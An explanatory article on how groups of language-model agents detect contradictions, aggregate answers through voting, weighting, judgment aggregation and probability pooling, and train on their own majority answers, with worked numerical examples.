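# How learning agents settle contradictions and reach consensus, and what happens when they train on it

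## What it means for learning agents to reach a consensus

Consensus among learning agents is the single answer or decision that a group adopts for a problem all its members have worked on, whether or not every member accepts it. Each agent is a learner that produces its own solution. Most agents today are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Research on how these groups settle contradictions draws on social choice theory (the study of how individual votes and judgments become collective ones), game theory, distributed computing and machine learning.

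Suppose three agents translate the same word problem into arithmetic. Two write 2 + 2 × 5 and answer 12, while the third writes (2 + 2) × 5 and answers 20. The person who asked needs one number, and the developer wants the agents to do better next time, but nobody has an answer key. The right answer depends on the wording of the problem, and the two-to-one majority is at best indirect evidence of which translation matches it.

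*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same structure in which the correct answer is known to be 13. Three large language model (LLM) agents start with the answers 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, one of the two agents that answered 17 finds its mistake, and the majority moves to 13. A system that stopped after the first round would have returned 17.

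### Why the agents differ in the first place

A language model builds its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A second run of the same prompt may draw a different token early on, which changes the rest of the solution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1, the program uses these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about 0.69 and 0.31. Near 0, it almost always picks the more likely token.

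Many different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, so the probability that a model answers 12 is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in 12. Nobody can compute that sum directly, but one can estimate it by sampling many solutions and counting how many end in 12. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 solutions per question for this purpose. If the model's probability of answering 12 is 0.6, about 38 of the 64 will end in 12.

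One model can therefore contradict itself, and the three agents in the case may be three copies of one model, three different models, or copies that communicate with each other. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) distinguishes repeated samples from one model, which are generated in parallel without access to each other, from debate, in which agents communicate over several rounds and each round depends on the one before. The tally 12, 12, 20 looks the same in all of these arrangements.

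### Four steps: record, settle, test, train

The group in the case has to record the contradiction, settle it, test the agreement that results and train on it.

Recording whether agents agree is trivial when the answers are whole numbers. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, puts it into a standard form and compares the results. Free text takes more judgment. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a separate model, a "consensus judge", which is instructed to count aliases, abbreviations and spelling variants as agreement, and to reject agreement if any answer names a different entity, date or number or overlaps only partly with another. The designer must also decide how much of each solution to keep. Final answers show only that one agent got 12 and another got 20, while whole solutions also show that the agents diverged when they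 translated the text into arithmetic, a step somebody could go back and check.

To settle the contradiction, the group needs an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns the agents' outputs into one group output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a function that assigns a group decision to every possible combination of votes. Majority voting is one such function, and so is always adopting agent 1's answer. Three agents choosing between two answers can produce eight combinations of votes, and if the rule may return either answer or a tie for each combination, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. The designer has to choose among them based on what the rule should achieve, because the votes alone don't determine which rule is better. Some systems don't use a fixed count. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, when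 the judge finds no consensus, a moderator model reads the answers from all rounds of the debate, picks the most likely one and gives it a confidence score from 0 to 100.

Any voting rule would return the same output for the same votes even if the truth were different, so agreement needs a further test. One test is whether the agreement lasts. Aegean, a protocol by Ruan and colleagues, commits to an answer only when enough agents agree and their agreement holds from round to round. That guards against an accidental majority such as 17, 17, 13, but three agents with the same misreading would also agree from round to round. Another test is evidence from outside the group. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check by an external tool between the majority vote and the training. Such a check is only as useful as it is relevant to the dispute. A calculator would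 confirm both that 2 + 2 × 5 is 12 and that (2 + 2) × 5 is 20, so it would not settle the three agents' disagreement.

These agents learn by training on the result, usually through reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, and each receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities, so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward is 1 if the output matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. People have to write these keys, which Zuo and colleagues argue becomes impractical as problems grow harder and more numerous. Their method uses the majority answer in place of the key. Such an answer, which the agents produced themselves but training treats as correct, is called a pseudo-label. *SelectTTRL* (2026) keeps this reward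 and changes only which questions the model trains on.

The pseudo-label is 12, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Both works update the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so the two solutions that reached 12 get about +0.71 each and the solution that reached 20 gets about −1.41. GRPO then makes the first two solutions more likely and the third less likely. If the rewards had come from an answer key that gave 20, the same formula would have produced the opposite signs: −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. If all three agents had answered 12, each reward would equal the average and the question would not push the model in any direction.

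Other designs train on more than the final answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the case of learning agents that train on their own consensus. Three copies of one model each write a solution, read the others' and revise once. The final solutions are then divided into those that support the majority answer and those that dissent from it. In one version, the model learns to imitate the supporting solutions. In others, it learns from the contrast between the full reasoning of the two groups.

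The idea that agents can learn from contradictions is older than language models. *Adaptive Interaction Using the Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture (AAOSA)* describes a network of software agents that pass a user's request along until one of them claims it. If several claim it, or none does, the system treats this as a contradiction and can use it to locate the agent whose behaviour needs correcting. One of its remedies is to adjust the agents' policy after asking the user, who has no part in training on consensus.

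Settling a contradiction is different from training on it, though both can start from the same vote. When agents only combine their outputs to answer a question, their parameters don't change. If they are asked the same question again, they will be as likely to give each answer as they were before, so a wrong vote affects only one answer. Training changes these probabilities, including for questions on which the agents never voted, so a wrong vote can also cause errors in later answers.

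### No standard algorithm for the whole

No established algorithm covers all four steps for every kind of problem. Aegean settles contradictions and checks that the agreement is stable, but does not train anything. Zuo and colleagues train on the majority's answer without testing it independently, and Samanta and colleagues add debate but also accept the majority's answer untested. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) also combines debate with reinforcement learning and needs no answer key. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* covers most of the steps, with a vote, a test and an update, but only for answers that a tool can check. A survey by Wang, Guo and colleagues, *Internet of Agents* (2025), lists arbitration, self-consistency checks, collective reasoning and hierarchies of local groups as separate mechanisms for different difficulties.

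Fields that study agreement define it differently. In distributed computing, consensus protocols such as Paxos and Raft make several servers commit to one value and keep to it when some of them fail. Any value proposed by a server is acceptable. This requirement suits a replicated database but, as Ruan and colleagues point out, is far too weak for a word problem, because a majority of agents may reach the same wrong solution. They instead require the output to be at least as good as the best solution among some majority of the agents. This definition relies on a function that scores solutions, which no agent can access. Whether a protocol meets the requirement therefore depends on the assumption that agents improve when they read better reasoning.

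In other work, consensus means that opinions converge over time. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, let language models exchange messages over a network and scored the sentiment of each message. Disagreement usually decayed exponentially, but the opinion the models converged on depended little on their initial opinions and a good deal on the topic and their built-in biases. This kind of consensus reflects the agents' training more than the views they brought to the discussion. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (2025) adds that agents may converge on an opinion while their underlying beliefs still differ, and classes such a consensus as unstable.

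Agents can also discuss a problem and then each decide alone. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, call this implicit consensus, as distinct from explicit consensus, where the group adopts one action, for instance by a vote. When conditions changed quickly in their simulation of drones responding to disasters on a grid, implicit groups kept coverage above 0.95 in many trials, while explicit groups fell below 0.65 because the vote tended to send every drone to the same zone. The result is strong for tasks in which agents should spread out, but it does not transfer to the three agents with the word problem, who must give one number.

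### Three kinds of conflict

The choice of rule depends on what the agents disagree about. In the word problem they disagree about a fact, and the right answer is the same whatever procedure the group uses. A good rule for such a conflict gives the right answer as often as possible. Compromise doesn't help here, because the midpoint of 12 and 20 is 16, which is wrong on both readings.

Now suppose that 12 and 20 are hours of computer time, and that the agents must agree on how long a shared job may run. Neither number is false, because the agents simply want different outcomes. 16 may be a sensible settlement, but there is no "most likely" answer for a moderator to find. Bargaining methods suit this kind of conflict better, and they start from what each party would get without an agreement. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) studied language models in such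 conflicts and found large differences between them. Most of the open-source models reached consensus less often than humans do, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol followed the majority more strictly and held less firmly to its own position. An agent that joins the majority in a dispute over a fact may be correcting an error, but in a dispute over outcomes it is making a concession, and whoever it represents may have reason to object.

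The remaining kind is a conflict over linked claims, where the answer to one question depends logically on the answers to others. The standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, is a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if and only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
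|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions in each column contradict one another when combined. The majority holds that the contract forbade the action, that the defendant did it, and that she is not liable. The court can vote on the two premises and derive the verdict, which makes her liable, or vote on the verdict alone, which makes her not liable. Because the two procedures give opposite results on identical opinions, the court has to choose between them on other grounds.

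A learning agent's solution to a word problem is a series of claims about what the text means, which operation comes first and what the result is. If agents vote on each claim separately, the winning claims can form a solution that contradicts itself and that no agent wrote. Voting only on final answers avoids this inconsistency, but it doesn't record where the agents disagreed, and it can reward a solution that reached the majority's answer by bad reasoning.

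A group that treats its own answer as the truth runs two risks. First, several agents may make the same mistake on the same question. Voting does not cancel this shared error, and training on the vote can strengthen it. Second, the group may lose a minority-correct answer, which is a correct answer that gets fewer votes than some wrong answer. The vote discards it, and training can then make it too rare for the agents to produce again.

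## Finding and recording where the agents contradict each other

### Answers, claims or steps

A designer first has to decide which parts of the agents' solutions to compare. Final answers are the easiest to compare, but two agents can reach the same answer for reasons that exclude each other. Gogol Merletti's *The Principle of Naturality* gives the example of a company with two directors, one who wants to expand into new markets and one who wants to consolidate in the current ones. The company can't afford both. The first director expects more revenue from new customers and the second from existing customers, and both conclude that the company's finances will improve. A system that compares only conclusions would record agreement. That may be enough for a mediator looking for common ground, but not for agents that will train on whole solutions, because they also learn the reasoning.

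Comparing single claims would catch the conflict between the directors, but a program first has to extract the claims, and extraction loses content. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, had GPT-5 extract the facts from a request for a software project plan and then write the plan from those facts alone. A judge model rated the result worse than a plan written directly from the request in 41 of 100 runs, and better in 34. The extracted facts included the software's named components but often left out requirements that applied to all of them, such as monitoring and security. If extraction also drops requirements from the agents' solutions, the comparison will miss any dispute about them.

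Comparing two solutions step by step shows where they differ, but different steps don't have to contradict each other. To work out 2 × (3 + 4), one agent may add first and get 2 × 7, while another multiplies out and gets 6 + 8. Both steps are correct and lead to 14.

### Nogoods

The strictest way to record a contradiction comes from distributed constraint satisfaction, which Makoto Yokoo and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Asynchronous Partial Overlay* (2011) defines a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a finite set of values for each variable, and constraints that return true or false for a combination of values. In the distributed version, each agent controls one or more variables and knows the constraints on them. An agent records a contradiction as a nogood, which is a combination of values it has found to be impossible.

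*DisCSPs with Privacy Recast as Planning Problems for Utility-based Agents* (2016) describes how agents exchange messages in asynchronous backtracking, an algorithm in which all agents work at the same time and have a fixed order of priority. Suppose three agents each have to place a job on machine 1 or machine 2. Agent 3's job can't share a machine with either of the others, and agent 2's job runs only on machine 2.

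1. Agent 1 picks machine 1, agent 2 picks machine 2, and both tell agent 3.
2. Agent 3 has no machine left. It derives the nogood "agent 1 on machine 1 and agent 2 on machine 2" and sends it to agent 2, which has the lower priority of the two.
3. Agent 2 adds the nogood to its constraints and asks agent 1 to keep it informed from now on. It has no other machine to move to, so it derives a shorter nogood, "agent 1 on machine 1", and sends that to agent 1.
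4. Agent 1 moves to machine 2 and tells the others. Agent 3 takes machine 1, and every constraint holds.

The nogood in step 2 doesn't show which agent has to change. Agent 3 first sent its nogood to agent 2, but agent 1 turns out to be the one that has to change. Agents also keep the nogoods they receive as constraints, so they don't try the same combination again. This method depends on constraints that return a definite true or false, and nobody has such a constraint for whether a sentence in a word problem means "add first".

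### Argument graphs

When agents disagree about reasons, a graph can record which arguments support or attack which others. In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, Rago, Li and Toni (2023) give each agent a private graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges are attacks and supports. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is the agent's view of it before considering any others. The agents then contribute attacks and supports to a shared graph, and each can add what it learns there to its private graph.

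In one of the scoring methods they use, an argument with base score *b*, attackers of combined strength *a* and supporters of combined strength *s* gets the strength

*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if *a* ≥ *s*, and *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) otherwise.

Two attackers with strengths *x* and *y* have the combined strength *x* + *y* − *xy*, and supporters combine in the same way.

An agent's graph for the word problem might use the base scores from an example by Rago and colleagues. The claim "the answer is 12" has a base score of 0.7. The argument "the text groups the first two numbers" (0.8) attacks the claim, and "multiplication comes before addition" (0.4) supports it. Another argument, "the sentence before mentions them together" (0.6), supports the attacking argument. The attacking argument's strength rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the claim's falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × (0.92 − 0.4) = 0.336. The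 agent rejects the claim because its strength is below 0.5. If another agent then counters the attacking argument with "a comma separates them", and the first agent gives this a base score of 0.8, the attacking argument's strength drops to 0.64, the claim's rises to 0.532, and the first agent accepts the claim.

Unlike a list of final answers, the graph shows which argument changed the agent's mind. Its numbers are only as reliable as the base scores, and 0.336 and 0.532 are close enough to the threshold that slightly different scores would have left the verdict unchanged. Rago and colleagues also assume that somebody has already translated each agent's reasoning into such a graph, which is most of the work for language models.

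### Classifiers of entailment and contradiction

A classifier of entailment and contradiction reads an ordered pair of ordinary sentences and returns three probabilities that sum to 1: that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Measuring how similar two texts are can't replace this, because incompatible statements can be about the same topic and use nearly the same words, as in "The company must expand to new markets" and "the company must consolidate current markets." Gogol Merletti found that methods based on similarity alone had a precision of at most 7.2% in identifying compatible claims.

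Gogol Merletti runs the classifier in both directions and treats two claims as equivalent if the average probability of entailment is at least 0.55 and the probability of contradiction is below 0.30 in each direction. A pair can pass even when only one claim implies the other, since entailment scores of 0.95 and 0.20 average 0.575. A language model also checks for reversed roles, which is meant to catch such pairs. The method replaces each party's name with "actor" because the classifier's associations with countries such as Egypt and Ethiopia affected its results.

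Some systems combine a classifier with a language model. *LegalWiz* (2025), which looks for contradictions in legal documents, weights the two results by their confidence. If the classifier detects a contradiction with confidence 0.9 and the language model detects none with confidence 0.6, the score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Human annotators then check the pairs with high scores. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) turns such scores into a training signal. If the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8 and rules it out to degree 0.7, the claim's truth value would have to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.3, which is impossible. Training adjusts the system to reduce such contradictions.

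Checking every pair takes much more work as the number of claims grows, since 30 claims form 435 pairs and 100 claims form 4,950. It also misses contradictions that only appear when three or more claims are considered together. Suppose there are only two machines. One agent reports that jobs 1 and 2 ran on different machines, another that jobs 2 and 3 did, and a third that jobs 1 and 3 did. Any two of these reports can be true together, but all three can't. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger sets of this kind also exist.

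The QXR method asks a language model whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If the answer is no, QXR splits the set and asks about each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each, so QXR keeps one half in the set being checked while it narrows down the other. It ends with a minimal conflicting set, whose claims can't all be true but become consistent when any one of them is removed. This set is close to a nogood written in plain language. QXR then deletes as few claims as it can to break all the conflicts found, and repeats the process until the model finds no more conflicts.

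He and colleagues compared this with asking a model directly for the largest consistent subset. On claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia edits, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when asked directly and 97% with QXR. On another dataset, FEVER, it kept 98% when asked directly and 96% with QXR. The method therefore helps most when the model, asked directly, throws out too many valid claims. The conflicts planted in VitaminC were all between two claims, so that result is little evidence of how the method handles contradictions that checking pairs would miss.

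Deleting as few claims as possible is also a kind of majority vote. If five agents make the same false claim and a sixth contradicts them, deleting only the sixth agent's claim resolves all five conflicts. He and colleagues warn that their method may suppress valid minority evidence, and they suggest penalizing the deletion of reliable claims more heavily.

### When the majority contradicts itself

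The contradiction in the three judges' majority opinions is called the discursive dilemma. It can also arise when agents check a two-step solution. Let P be "the first step is valid", Q "the second step is valid" and R "the whole solution is valid", where R holds exactly when P and Q do. Agent 1 accepts all three, agent 2 accepts only P, and agent 3 accepts only Q. The majority therefore accepts P and Q but rejects R.

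List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that better vote counting can't remove the problem. Their theorem asks for an aggregation rule that meets these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which agent holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the agents' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
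- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent and complete, and include whatever follows from them.

No rule meets all four when the propositions are connected like P, Q and R. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of agents who accept a proposition can matter. P, Q and "not R" are each accepted by two of the three agents, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, the result is a contradiction. If it rejects them, it has to accept R, but R implies P, which it has rejected.

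Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, discuss related conditions that require the group to adopt unanimous judgments and forbid a dictator. Whether a rule can meet these conditions depends on how the propositions are connected.

Every repair gives up one of List and Pettit's conditions. If the group decides the premises first, it accepts R here and gives up systematicity. If it decides the conclusion first, it rejects R and gives up completeness, because it does not decide which step failed.

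Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, ask which procedures find the right conclusion when there is one. A small calculation shows that the answer can depend on whether the solution being judged is valid. Suppose each agent judges each step correctly with probability 0.7, independently of all other judgments. If both steps are valid, deciding the premises first gives the right verdict on R 61% of the time, compared with 49% for deciding the conclusion first. If exactly one step is invalid, deciding the conclusion first does better, at 89% compared with 83%. The choice therefore depends on whether the agents mostly produce valid solutions, and on whether rejecting a valid solution is worse than accepting an invalid one.

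Another repair is to find the consistent set of judgments nearest to all the agents' judgments. This method comes from belief merging, a field of computer science that studies how to combine conflicting sets of beliefs into one consistent set. A merging operator (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2002) takes the agents' beliefs and a constraint, and picks the nearest result that satisfies the constraint. Here the constraint is that R holds exactly when P and Q both do, and the distance between two sets is the number of propositions on which they differ.

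| P, Q, R | Distance to agent 1 | Distance to agent 2 | Distance to agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The result is a three-way tie between the agents' own judgments. The majority set would have a total distance of only 3, but the constraint rules it out because it is contradictory. Choosing the set with the smallest maximum distance to any agent doesn't break the tie, because the same three sets all have a maximum of 2.

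Reliability weights can break the tie, but a tiny difference in weight can then decide the result. If the agents have weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the weighted totals for their three sets are 1.32, 1.34 and 1.34. Agent 1's set has the lowest total and wins, so the group accepts R even though agents with 66% of the weight reject it. The weights therefore need to come from good evidence. In Sulc's simulations, drones compare each other's messages with what they see themselves, and the system learns from the contradictions how far to trust each drone. These simulations are illustrations rather than benchmarks, and Sulc reports that a simple ranking does nearly as well on the drone task.

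Repetition can also break the tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* cite a result by Konieczny and Pino Pérez about merging by summed distances. If one keeps merging in the same admissible set of beliefs, the merged beliefs eventually imply that set. In the table, counting agent 1 twice is enough to make its judgments win. Two copies of one model that make the same judgments have the same effect, and the designer may not notice.

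The remaining way out is to give up universal domain. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the majority stays consistent if the agents can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The three agents can't be lined up this way. Putting agent 1 in the middle works for P and Q but not for R, which agent 1 accepts and the agents on both sides reject. A designer can check before the vote whether such an order exists, but can't make the agents fit one.

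### Agents that look for contradictions

Recent systems often leave all this to a language model. *NightFeats @ MMU-RAGent NeurIPS 2025* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which one agent extracts facts from retrieved documents, groups them and grades the contradictions by severity. The system settles minor contradictions, such as differences in wording, by weighting the facts. Important and critical ones trigger up to two rounds of searches for more evidence. The limit stops the agents from revising the facts indefinitely, but a contradiction may remain after both rounds.

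Freeman and colleagues tested a reconciling agent on a simulated business software failure with six simultaneous symptoms. Four agents in a chain worked out the cause, the severity, the remedy and a final report. A fifth, the reconciler, then read all four outputs, looked for contradictions and wrote a consistent report. A judge model preferred this report to a single agent's in all 10 runs, compared with 80 of 100 runs for the chain without a reconciler. This is weak evidence that the reconciler helps, because ten wins in a row would happen about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) even if it made no difference. Every run also used the same incident, and the judge was the same model that wrote the reports. It judged overall quality and didn't count the contradictions found or resolved.

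*AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) tested a more structured method on a larger scale. A decision agent lists the possible answers and marks each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each one. It then provisionally picks the answer with the least evidence against it and looks for objections. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with candidate answers from the model GLM-4-9B, plurality voting scored 67.7%, a decision agent without this procedure scored 70.6%, and one trained on it scored 79.6%.

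Much of that gain may not come from the training. An existing reasoning model of the same size scored 78.9% when only prompted to follow the procedure, and it slightly outscored the trained agent when the candidate answers came from Llama-3-8B (76.8% against 76.4%). The decision agent is also a different model from the one that produced the candidate answers, so it may be able to answer some of the questions without them.

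### False alarms and missing contradictions

Many claims that seem to contradict each other can both be true. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a friend who claims to love French food but avoids the local French restaurant. The restaurant may just be bad. Human annotators disagree about such cases in the datasets used for contradiction classifiers, so no threshold will remove all the false alarms. If the system deletes claims to restore consistency, each false alarm can lead it to delete a true claim.

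Similarity scores can also miss real differences. In another experiment, Freeman and colleagues had a model write the same plan repeatedly until two successive versions scored at least 0.85 for similarity. Some pairs passed even though only one version included the setup for automatically testing and releasing the software.

Agents can agree on a coherent but wrong conclusion when the facts that contradict it drop out of their discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that facts get lost as agents deliberate. In its experiments, the group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of cases that the underlying model could judge correctly with the full context.

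If every agent makes the same error, there is no contradiction to record. When all three agents translate the word problem as 2 + 2 × 5 but the text means (2 + 2) × 5, no agent derives a nogood or adds an attack to the graph, and a classifier finds that each solution entails the others. In a chain of agents, a single mistake can produce this agreement. In the software failure that Freeman and colleagues simulated, a wrong diagnosis by the first agent would pass to the agents responsible for severity, remedy and report, and the reconciler would receive four documents that agree on the wrong diagnosis.

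## Combining answers by voting and weighting

When agents disagree about a fact, the simplest way to settle it is to count their answers. The classic argument for counting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem makes two assumptions:

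- Competence: every agent has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: whether one agent is right makes no difference to the probability that another is right.

If both hold, the majority of an odd number of agents becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

If three agents each have *p* = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Two more agents can change the result only if the first three split two to one. They turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability 0.189 × 0.7² = 0.093, and a right one into a wrong one with probability 0.441 × 0.3² = 0.040. The difference is 5.3 percentage points, so a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time.

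If *p* is below 1/2, the losses are larger than the gains, and every additional pair of agents makes the group worse.

| Each agent's accuracy | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every question | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 on every question | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.45 on the rest | 67.5% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 68.3% |

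The last row illustrates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a tension between the two assumptions. Agents that see the same evidence tend to be right or wrong together, so their votes are not independent across all questions. Their votes can be independent within one kind of question, but some kinds will be misleading, and agents are wrong more often than right on those. In the table, the agents are right 67.5% of the time on average, yet a very large group would be right only 50% of the time, because it would get every easy question right and every misleading one wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites the same pattern in language models, where voting accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of calls grows.

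### More than two possible answers

A word problem has many possible answers, so the most frequent one can win with far less than half the votes. Choosing the most frequent answer is called self-consistency when the votes are repeated samples from one model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this can work even if the model is right only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

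Voting over more samples helps in the long run only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each. If ties are broken at random, the vote is right 34% of the time with three samples and about 97% of the time with 64. Now suppose one wrong answer has probability 0.4 and three others have 0.1 each. Three samples are still slightly better than one (30.6% against 30%), because the wrong answers sometimes split the vote. But with 64 samples the vote is right only about 17% of the time, and this falls towards zero as more samples are added.

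*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nevertheless states that accuracy always improves with more samples, citing a rise from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions in GPQA Diamond for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

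Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. If the right answer has probability 0.2, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 points, but if it is the most likely answer, with probability 0.4, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses. Both models are small, and Llama does barely better than guessing. Bahuguna tried to include reasoning models but could not evaluate them within budget, so these rates may not apply to stronger systems.

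### Log-odds weights

Plain counting also ignores differences in accuracy between agents. Suppose three independent agents answer a two-way question with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right if all three are right (0.324), if the best agent and only one other are right (0.432), or if only the two weaker agents are right (0.036). These probabilities add up to 0.792, which is below 0.9, so the group would do better to ask the best agent alone.

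Bayes' rule gives the weights that fix this. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely at the start, the best agent votes for A, and the other two vote for B. If A is right, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B, so the group should choose A.

More generally, a vote for A from an agent with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds of A by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each agent gets the weight

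*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the answer with the larger total wins. The best agent's weight is 2.20, and the other two have 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule is right more often if the agents are independent and their accuracies are known, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts. If one answer was likelier before the vote, its log-odds are simply added to its total. An agent that is right half the time gets no weight, a point *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) makes about language models used as judges. An agent that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer.

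In this example, the weighted vote always follows the best agent. Overruling it would take six agents with an accuracy of 0.6, all voting the other way. The two weaker votes only affect how confident the group should be in the best agent's answer, which is 95% when both agree with it and 80% when both disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weighted vote beats every single agent unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, for instance, the two weaker agents can overrule the strongest, and the group is right 82.6% of the time.

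For a question with *K* possible answers, Ai and colleagues derive the weight ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)), assuming all wrong answers are equally likely. Agreement between weaker agents counts for more as *K* grows, because independent agents are less likely to make the same mistake when there are more wrong answers. If the two agents with accuracy 0.6 agree, the agent with accuracy 0.9 still outweighs them when there are four options, but ties with them when there are five and loses when there are six. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, agents make the same mistake much more often, and the formula gives their agreement too much weight.

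### Pooling probabilities

Agents can also report probabilities. Suppose one agent gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. A linear pool takes the average, 0.75. A logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean for each possibility and rescales the results to sum to 1. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.735 for 12 and √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2 against it, so the pooled probability is 0.735/0.935, or about 0.79. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this pool as an average of the experts' evidence. A third method, the multiplicative pool, multiplies the probabilities without taking a root.

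| Pool | Agents report 0.9 and 0.6 | Both agents report 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Multiplicative | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the linear pool makes sense as a fair procedure, in which the group's probability for an event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event. To make good use of the evidence, they prefer the logarithmic or multiplicative pool, depending on what information the agents have. The logarithmic pool suits agents that have the same information. If two such agents both report 0.6, the second report adds no evidence, so the group should stay at 0.6. The multiplicative pool suits agents with private information. If two agents each started at 0.5 and moved to 0.6 because of separate evidence, their combined evidence supports 0.69. Log-odds voting also adds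 up evidence in this way. Copies of one model that read the same question share almost all their information, so the logarithmic pool is usually the safer choice for them.

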